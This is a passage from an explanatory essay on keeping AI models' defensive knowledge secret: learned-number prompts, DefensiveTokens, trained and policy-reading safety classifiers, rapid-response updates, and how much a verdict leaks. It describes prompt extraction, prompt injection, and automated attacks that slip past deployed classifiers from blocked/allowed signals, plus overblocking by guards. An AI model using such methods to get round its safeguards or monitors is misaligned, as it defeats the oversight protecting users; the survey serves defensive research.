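In tests by Yang and colleagues, PromptKeeper reduced leakage considerably on two small models. On a third, Llama-3.1-8B, it did little better than an instruction to keep the prompt secret. The quality of ordinary answers fell on all three models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, which occur because ordinary answers to open-ended questions vary more than the method assumes.

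An easier way to detect copying is for the operator to put a random marker string in the prompt and have software check replies for it. False alarms should be very rare, since a normal reply is very unlikely to contain the string. But the check won't detect a leak if the attacker asks for a summary of the prompt, or for a part that doesn't contain the string.

Markers may be more useful after a leak. If a copy posted online contains the marker string, the operator knows it came from the real prompt. If each version has its own string, the operator also knows which version leaked. An invented detail, such as a form number that doesn't exist, might even survive paraphrasing. But a copy without the marker could still be genuine, so a missing marker doesn't rule out a leak.

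### Replacing the words with numbers

A model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Text can produce only the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary, but someone who runs the model can feed it any numbers directly. Several defenses therefore search for numbers that don't correspond to any words but make the model behave as if it had read the prompt.

ProxyPrompt starts with the original prompt $p$ and about 100 questions typical of the bot's work, $Q$. It then adjusts a set of numbers $\tilde{p}$ to make the following sum as small as possible:

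$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} L\big(f_{p}(q),\,f_{\tilde p}(q)\big)\;+\;L\big(f_{\tilde p+r}(q'),\,t\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's answer and $L$ measures how far apart two answers are. The left-hand term keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to those it gave with the original prompt. The right-hand term trains the model to respond to $q'$, a plain request for the prompt, with a decoy sentence $t$. The text $r$, used only during training, tells the model to comply with that request, because otherwise it might carry on with its task.

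Zhuang and colleagues report that ProxyPrompt protected 95% of the 264 model-prompt combinations, compared with 43% for the five-word filter. The bots kept at least 93% of their normal performance on every task. The learned numbers were very far from those of any real token, so the model had no exact words to repeat.

*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) also replaces the prompt with learned numbers, but without a decoy. In one of its examples, an extraction request recovered an ordinary prompt in full but got only a short in-character reply from the protected bot. In 2025, Cao and colleagues proposed a similar method called system vectors. These go into the model's middle layers instead of its input, so the input contains no system prompt for the model to repeat.

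Yang and colleagues found that both methods prevented leaks but made the bots noticeably worse at their tasks. They compared both methods with their own, AREA, which keeps the original text. The table gives their results on Llama-3.1-8B. Another model scored leakage and answer quality from 1 to 10, with 1 being the best possible leakage score.

| Defense | Leakage | Answer quality | Tuning time per prompt |
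|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep the prompt secret | 6.1 | 7.6 | none |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 1.1 | 5.3 | 39 minutes |
| System vectors | 1.1 | 4.4 | 30 minutes |
| AREA | 1.4 | 7.1 | 9 minutes |

The loss of quality seems to conflict with the ProxyPrompt results. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a version without the decoy, which is much like Prompt Obfuscation, and it kept nearly all of its performance. The training questions may explain the difference. Zhuang and colleagues used questions that resembled each bot's real work, while Yang and colleagues tuned Prompt Obfuscation on general trivia-style questions. An operator with good examples of its own traffic might therefore do better than the table suggests.

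None of these studies tested whether learned numbers can replace a list of attacks, and their results may not carry over. ProxyPrompt preserves the bot's answers to the questions used in tuning. If those are all ordinary questions, nothing in the process makes the bot keep refusing attacks. To preserve those refusals, the operator would have to include examples of each listed attack in the tuning questions, and perhaps several disguised versions of each.

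The few leaks in the ProxyPrompt tests also matter more when the hidden text is a list of attacks. All 14 revealed the general purpose of a prompt but none of its detailed instructions. Zhuang and colleagues reasonably point out that a bot's general purpose is often not secret. But the shop would want to hide even the general idea of a warning about borrowed photographs.

Changing the list would also be slow. A rule memory can add a sentence after each successful attack, but learned numbers need tuning again, and nobody can read the result to check it. As a partial remedy, Zhuang and colleagues suggest turning only the sensitive instructions into numbers and leaving the rest as text the operator can edit. They also warn that someone could use the method to hide harmful instructions from oversight.

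Customers of a closed commercial model usually can't use any of this, because they can only send text through the provider's interface. Tuning the replacement and feeding it in both require access to the model's internal numbers. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that providers could offer tuning as a service, as OpenAI already does for some other kinds of customization. An operator running an open model can do the tuning itself, but its other software may not support inserting the replacement. Yang and colleagues left system vectors out of their agent tests because the agent framework had no way to insert them.

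AREA avoids the loss of quality because it doesn't hide the text. Yang and colleagues found that when extraction succeeds, the model's attention (the weight it gives each earlier token as it writes) tends to shift from the operator's secrecy instruction to the attacker's request. AREA adds eight learned tokens after the instruction to shift attention back to it.

This worked less well against a persistent attacker. After 90 rounds of rewording, the closest copies reached a similarity of about 0.67. The researchers picked them by comparing each attempt with the true prompt, which a real attacker couldn't do. The leaked text was mostly paraphrase and general restatement, which would be enough to reveal a list of attack patterns.

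### Tokens that contain no description

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the operator's prompt as text and placed five tokens made of learned numbers in front of it. They tuned these tokens on ordinary tasks, half of which contained planted instructions, so that the model would answer as if the planted instructions were absent. The tokens therefore improve the model's resistance to prompt injection without describing any attack.

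The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. People wrote the attacks in the first column, and software searched for those in the second. The third column covers attempts to make an agent use a tool against its user's interests.

| Defense | Handwritten attacks | Machine-searched attacks | Attacks on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 95% | 27% |
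| Written warning to ignore planted instructions | 27% | 98% | 33% |
| Repeating the user's task after the document | 11% | nearly 100% | 13% |
| Five DefensiveTokens | 0.2% | 49% | 5% |
| Retraining the whole model | 0.2% | 29% | 0.6% |

The machine-searched attacks used the tokens' exact values. By the arithmetic for premise 4, the tokens were worth having even if every attacker had a copy of them, since 49% is well below 95%. The test doesn't show how much having a copy helped, because no attacker searched without one.

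The two written defenses, neither of which contains attack knowledge, also provide some evidence about wording. The warning did nothing against the handwritten attacks and seemed to make the agents slightly worse. Repeating the user's task cut both rates by more than half, so telling the model what to do can work better than warning it about an attack. This didn't hold for the machine-searched attacks, and repeating the task helped much less on some of the paper's other tests.

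The researchers say that DefensiveTokens work only when the user is honest and the attack comes from outside material, so they would do nothing against a jailbreak by a customer who is trying to cheat the refund bot. The model's provider must also make and release the tokens. Making them took about an hour on four graphics processors for these small models.

### Training the knowledge into the model

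If a model has learned to resist attacks, its prompt doesn't have to describe them. The last row of the table shows the results for models that the researchers retrained on the same kind of examples they used for the tokens. Retraining protected against attacks on agents better than any other defense in the table, but it clearly reduced the quality of ordinary answers on one of the four models.

Developers can also teach a model written rules. OpenAI's December 2024 paper *Deliberative Alignment* describes a method for models that reason before they answer. The developer gives a model a request and the relevant safety rules, and asks it to reason about how the rules apply. A second model, which can also see the rules, keeps only the good examples. The developer then deletes the rules from those examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the rules itself. A further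 round of training rewards answers that follow the rules.

At run time, the model's input doesn't contain the rules, so a model asked to repeat its system prompt can't copy them from there. But the model may restate them in its reasoning, so developers have a reason to hide it from users. Li and colleagues found that showing users only the final answer made extraction harder but didn't prevent it.

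Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In the refund bot example, this approach is closest to the outcome level. A model that understands why a shop asks for evidence might reject a trick that nobody has listed. Anthropic can publish the reasons because they contain little that would help an attacker.

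The main drawback of training a defense into the model is that it is slow to update. Hu and Hooi argue that defenses fixed in a model's parameters can't adapt to a new attack while the model is in use, so the same attack can keep working. An operator can add a sentence to a prompt in a minute, but a trained defense stays the same until the developer updates the model. The model also serves many customers, and Yang and colleagues note that a platform would avoid retraining it for one application because this could make it worse at others. A small shop therefore can't expect the developer to train the model on the refund fraud it faces.

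Training a model on the text, rather than putting it in the prompt, doesn't guarantee secrecy either. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages from an unpublished document about its character and values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the passages came from a real document used in training and said most of the recovered versions were fairly faithful to it. Training on that document may also explain some of the principles the same model described in the JustAsk study, where it probably had no operator's prompt to reveal.

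The harm from such a leak depends on what the developer put in the training material. A model trained on a document that names unpublished attack patterns might be able to repeat them, while one trained only on examples of attacks and good responses may have no list to repeat, even if it recognizes the attacks reliably. A leak from training would be harder to fix than a leak from a prompt, because the operator can edit a prompt the same day, but the developer would have to retrain the model.

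## Do external classifiers keep the knowledge out of reach?

An external classifier keeps attack descriptions away from the model that talks to users, so an outsider can't get them by asking that model. The outsider still learns something from each verdict, and may find a request that gets through without learning what the classifier checks for. Training a classifier also requires a collection of attacks, which can be far more detailed than any defensive prompt. Even so, a classifier is a much safer place for attack knowledge than a prompt if users see only the verdict and the operator protects the training data.

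### How a verdict replaces the text

Suppose the online shop moves the warnings about refund fraud from its bot's prompt to a second model. That model reads each claim before the bot does and returns one word, "allow" or "refer". If it returns "refer", the shop's software passes the claim to a person. The bot can't recite the warning about borrowed photographs because it never receives that warning.

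A classifier can check the user's message, the chatbot's answer, or both. Checking the message stops an attack before the chatbot answers. Checking the answer helps because many jailbreaks disguise the request but still produce a recognizably harmful answer.

A trained classifier stores its knowledge of attacks in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Other classifiers are general language models that read a written policy with each message or fetch entries from a defense memory. These could still repeat the text they read to anyone who can see their output.

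Meta's Llama Guard models are among the best-known trained classifiers. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, each call gives the model a template listing 14 hazard categories, and the model returns "safe", or "unsafe" with codes for the categories involved. The template names subjects such as violent crimes but doesn't describe attack patterns. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the newest version, Llama Guard 4, as a 12-billion-parameter model that runs on a single graphics processor. Llama Guard 4 would probably be little use to the refund bot, since a false claim about a broken lamp looks like an ordinary complaint.

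An external classifier keeps its knowledge out of reach only if the software passes on nothing but the verdict. Some classifiers also explain their decisions, and an explanation that reaches the chatbot or the user could reveal what the classifier looks for. The support assistant that Quarkslab attacked leaked its classifier's output, among other things.

### Training from a constitution

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how to train such a classifier, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from a "constitution", which here means a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, not the document about Claude's values. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content includes how to acquire restricted chemicals.

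A model without safety training writes requests and answers that cover each item on the list. Software then makes more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by disguising them with jailbreak methods. Separately, a model writes new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. The researchers add a large pool of harmless text and fine-tune a language model to tell the harmless text from the rest.

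The attack knowledge therefore comes from the disguised examples and the technique descriptions. The constitution resembles an outcome rule for the refund bot, since it states what to prevent without describing any trick. Without the part that says what is permitted, the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests, as MEMBRANE's guard did before it learned from harmless examples.

The 2025 system used one classifier on the user's message and another on the chatbot's answer. After every token the chatbot wrote, the second classifier predicted whether the complete answer would be harmful, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

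Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. For the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable in a product.

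The second version was practical. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a figure that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* also gives. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. The tests included attack methods missing from the training data, but didn't include people trying to break this version. The paper therefore didn't show that a single system could be both practical and able to withstand determined people.

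The same tests included classifiers that keep attack knowledge as text. The researchers prompted a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to act as a classifier, in one case giving it 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the prompted ones, added fewer refusals, and used less computing. Moving the knowledge from text into weights therefore improved protection as well as secrecy.

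### What changed in 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the newest version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their tests of the old design had found attacks in which the request or the answer looked harmless on its own. They replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

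To reduce the cost, they added a cheap first check. A language model computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations, as it writes. A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so one alarming word shouldn't trigger it. If the score is high enough, a larger classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

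$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the larger classifier. The probe adds almost no cost because the chatbot has already computed the activations.

The table compares the four designs, with cost shown relative to the old design. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

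| Design | Computing cost | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the last design, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. The same system also refused very little ordinary traffic, a combination the 2025 tests had not shown.

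The new design accounts for a drop of about a third in the refusal rate, less than the reported 87%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the old design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The two intermediate designs refused even less.

The security improvement is also less certain than it looks in the table. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk flaws on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The saving in compute is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds about 1% to the compute used by the model it guards.

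An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate in one subject. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because too many were false alarms. Anthropic kept blocking some work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology. Biologists may therefore have had a much worse experience with these safeguards than a figure like 0.05% suggests.

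### Guards that read a policy or a memory

A trained classifier learns a policy from thousands of labeled examples, without being given the policy itself, so changing the policy means training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models with public weights that instead take the operator's policy as input alongside each message. They return a decision and the reasoning behind it.

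This would suit the shop well. It could write down its refund rules, including the one about the lamp photograph, and start using them the same day without collecting examples of fraud. When a new trick appeared, an employee could add a sentence to the rules.

The models are less impressive on accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a hard test in which a model had to judge each item correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did this 46% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52% for OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than either public model.

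Reading and reasoning about a policy also takes more computing. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. The company often runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only relevant material to the reasoning model.

With this kind of guard, the policy is still text in a language model's input, so someone who could talk to the guard might extract it. In OpenAI's tests, the larger model resisted 99% of attempts to extract its exact system prompt, and the smaller one resisted 87%. A paraphrase wouldn't have counted as a leak, so these figures probably overstate how well either model would protect a list of attack patterns. OpenAI advises against letting users talk to these models directly, and the policy's secrecy depends mainly on operators following that advice.

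Users can still influence the guard because they write the material it judges. In a related test, a user tried to make two models output a phrase that their system message forbade. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The test didn't measure whether a user could turn a "block" verdict into "allow", but the results are a reason to worry that one might.

The guard's reasoning has to stay private too, since it may contain quotes from the policy. Operators can read the reasoning to check decisions, though OpenAI warns that it sometimes includes invented material that doesn't match the policy.

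A guard that reads a defense memory has much the same advantages and weaknesses. Choi and colleagues point out that staff can read and delete each of MEMBRANE's cells individually, which nobody can do with a lesson stored in a classifier's weights. The cells stay on the operator's server, so the operator can protect them with the ordinary measures for a private database.

### Updating a classifier after a new attack

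Critics usually object that trained classifiers go out of date. *Rapid response* methods are meant to fix this by retraining the classifier soon after a new attack appears.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with six jailbreak methods, including PAIR, ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key. The defender sees one successful attack of each kind. Another language model summarizes how the attack works and writes up to 1,000 variants of it for other harmful subjects. The defender then fine-tunes a Llama Guard model on the variants and harmless requests, and sets the blocking threshold so that the guard refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

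Fine-tuning cut the success rate of the same six methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions, which the guard had not seen in training, by a factor of more than 15.

The variants accounted for most of this. Across both kinds of attack, the average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 12% without variants and 1.3% with them. Peng and colleagues also tried having a model write a defense prompt in response to each attack, then adding that prompt to the user's message. Without variants, the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, but extra examples barely improved it. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have an advantage over prompts when a defender can produce hundreds of examples, more than a prompt can reasonably hold.

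Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a similar process in a commercial product. The Chinese security company Sangfor runs a small guard with 1.7 billion parameters. When an attack gets past it, staff spend about two hours confirming the problem and collecting at least 30 examples. Software then does the rest:

1. It generates about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, which takes five hours.
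2. It checks them and keeps mainly those that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, which takes three hours.
3. It retrains the guard, which takes six hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and tests whether the new version still handles older threats.

This adds up to about 16 hours, or 24 when the guard needs a second stage of training. The same work used to take 40 to 90 hours by hand. Over two months in 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little existing text, in which the models that write the examples were weak.

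The updates also reduced overblocking. The original guard blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests, and the updated one blocked under 2%. But training on other threats gave the guard only limited protection against new ones. On an attack that disguises requests as mathematics, it scored 69 out of 100 before the update for that attack and 97 afterward. The score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

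A real case suggests that a large developer can respond to a jailbreak within weeks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked over 99% of attempts using the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls in June. That figure covers one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks modified versions.

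Rapid response can begin only after somebody notices a successful attack. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where one harmful answer does limited damage. A shop can accept a few bad refunds while its guard is updated, but an assistant that reveals how to make a dangerous weapon may do irreversible harm the first time.

### How much does a verdict reveal?

English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, because each letter is fairly predictable from those before it. A 2,500-character list, the length of the one in the JustAsk experiment, therefore carries about 2,500 bits. A classifier's yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so an outsider would need at least about 2,500 verdicts to recover the list. A chatbot with the list in its prompt could reveal it in a single answer.

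The real number would be higher. A verdict carries a full bit only when "allow" and "block" are equally likely. If the classifier blocks a share $b$ of the outsider's requests, each verdict carries on average at most

$$H(b)=-b\log_2 b-(1-b)\log_2(1-b)$$

bits. With 5% of requests blocked, that is 0.29 bits, and the minimum rises to about 8,700 verdicts.

More detailed verdicts lower the minimum number needed. If the guard outputs "safe" or one of 14 categories, each verdict can carry up to $\log_2 15\approx 3.9$ bits, and about 640 verdicts could be enough. An explanation of 100 characters can carry about 100 bits, so 25 explanations might be enough. An operator therefore has good reason to hide category codes and explanations from users, even when each one looks harmless.

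These figures are for recovering the exact wording, and recovering the gist requires much less information. Suppose an outsider has a catalog of 1,000 published methods and wants to know which 24 of them are on the list. There are about $10^{48}$ possible answers, which is 160 bits, so 160 verdicts could be enough in theory if the queries were perfectly chosen. Trying every method would take 1,000. Either way, the outsider would learn only about methods in the catalog, so an unpublished trick would stay hidden.

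An attacker needs only one request that passes, not the list. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, the first success takes $1/s$ attempts on average. At the 4.4% success rate in the 2025 tests, that is about 23 attempts, far fewer than 2,500. Real attempts aren't independent, and the test attacks had already worked on a model without safety training, so 23 is only an illustration. But a classifier can reveal almost none of its knowledge and still let a persistent attacker through within an hour.

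Limiting attempts helps more here than keeping more secret. In the same illustration, if the operator closes an account after three blocked requests, the attacker has about a 13% chance of succeeding before losing the account. The protection is weaker if new accounts are free.

### Studying the guard instead of asking it

Some attackers can avoid those limits by practicing on their own copy of the classifier. Anyone can download Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard and test requests on it as often as they like without the operator noticing. They can also see the model's confidence score for each request, which is much more informative than a yes or no. An operator who uses a public classifier unchanged should therefore assume that attackers have practiced on it.

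A public model with a private policy is harder to copy because the attacker has the model but not the policy. A private classifier fine-tuned from a public one is probably somewhere in between, since attacks on the original may still work. Anthropic's probe is even harder to study offline because it uses the activations of a model whose weights aren't public.

Attackers can imitate a guardrail even when its weights are private. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* showed this by building substitutes for commercial guardrails. A substitute behaves much like the original, but it doesn't necessarily contain any description of the attacks the original learned from.

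An attacker can also find an attack directly from a classifier's verdicts alone. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack got past deployed classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI using only information about whether each input was blocked. This is strong evidence that hiding a classifier's knowledge doesn't make the classifier secure.

The result is less alarming for ordinary operators because the attack took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Repeated blocks would normally get an account closed. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because judging each request separately misses an attack like this. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures.

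*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could help with that kind of monitoring without a list of attacks. Right after Claude answers, it assesses the safety of the conversation and reports whether the request may be harmful, how urgently a person should review it, and why. The added instruction is short and generic, so it would reveal nothing useful if it leaked.

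On Fable 5, this assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of conversations. These figures measure agreement with another classifier rather than accuracy. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers would depend heavily on the priority score. The assessment comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it could find the new attacks that rapid response needs.

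### The training data is another store

Moving attack knowledge from a defensive prompt into a classifier creates a training set that may be more dangerous than the prompt. The prompt might describe role-play attacks in one sentence, while the training set contains complete examples, often with the harmful subject included, which makes it a data hazard in Bostrom's terms. The training set can also be large, since Peng and colleagues' method turns one attack into as many as 1,000.

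The collection also tends to grow. Each time Sangfor updates its guard, it trains a fresh copy on all the examples it has kept, so that the guard can still handle older threats. The collection began with about 200,000 records, and the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail added between 12,000 and 17,000 more, including harmless ones.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) suggests a design that may need less storage. It trains a separate specialist guardrail for each new threat, leaves the existing ones unchanged, and uses a router to send each input to the relevant specialist. An operator might be able to delete a specialist's training examples once the specialist works, although this would make later repairs harder.

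No public-facing model reads the training data, so users can't extract it by asking a chatbot. The people and companies who help build the classifier are a more likely source of leaks. Ming and colleagues generate some of their examples with GPT-5, which OpenAI doesn't release for others to run, so using it means sending descriptions of new attacks to another company. An operator with very sensitive examples might prefer a model on its own servers, even if that model writes worse examples.

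The classifier's weights need protection as well. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier partly to predict the text of its training examples. Someone who stole the weights might be able to make it generate text close to those examples, though the researchers didn't test this. Users who receive only a decision to stop an answer don't have access to the weights.

Researchers disagree about how much of this material to publish. Sharma and colleagues leave out some details of their method for security reasons. Choi and colleagues released the attacks that MEMBRANE learned from, arguing that nobody can reproduce or audit a defense whose training data is secret. Those attacks all use published methods, so releasing them gives attackers little new. The release by Ming and colleagues is harder to judge because six of its nine test sets come mainly from customers' real traffic. The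 sets help other companies test their guards, but they also show attackers which requests once got past a commercial product.

### Speed, auditability and cost

Each way of storing attack knowledge has practical drawbacks that may matter more to an operator than secrecy. The figures in the table come from different systems, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| | Defensive prompt | Trained classifier | Policy-reading guard | Memory-reading guard |
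|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to add a new attack** | Minutes | 16–24 hours at Sangfor | Minutes | After one reviewed attack in MEMBRANE |
| **What staff can inspect** | The full text | Training data and test results | The policy and the guard's reasoning | Every stored entry |
| **Added computing** | A longer input | About 1% to 24% at Anthropic | Up to 16% of total computing in some OpenAI launches | Two model calls per request in MEMBRANE |
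| **What users can reach** | Possibly the text | Verdicts | Verdicts | Verdicts |

Speed is now a weaker argument for prompts, since a day's delay is acceptable for many kinds of attack. Some classifier updates are even quicker. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) makes small adjustments to an existing guard and typically needed two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard. However, it adapts only to inputs that look unusual. In Ming and colleagues' tests, it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language.

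A written prompt is easier to audit than a trained classifier. If the refund bot turns away an honest customer, an employee can find the sentence in the prompt that caused it and change it. With a classifier, the employee can read the constitution or the training examples, but has to test the classifier to find out what it learned. That also makes it harder to explain to a customer why the shop refused a claim.

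A classifier's cost depends heavily on scale and on access to the model. Anthropic's 1% is possible because the company can read its own chatbot's activations and spread the cost of training over an enormous number of conversations. A shop that rents its chatbot from another company can't build a probe that reads activations. It would have to pay for a separate guard model to read every message, unless its software can first pick out the few that ask for money.
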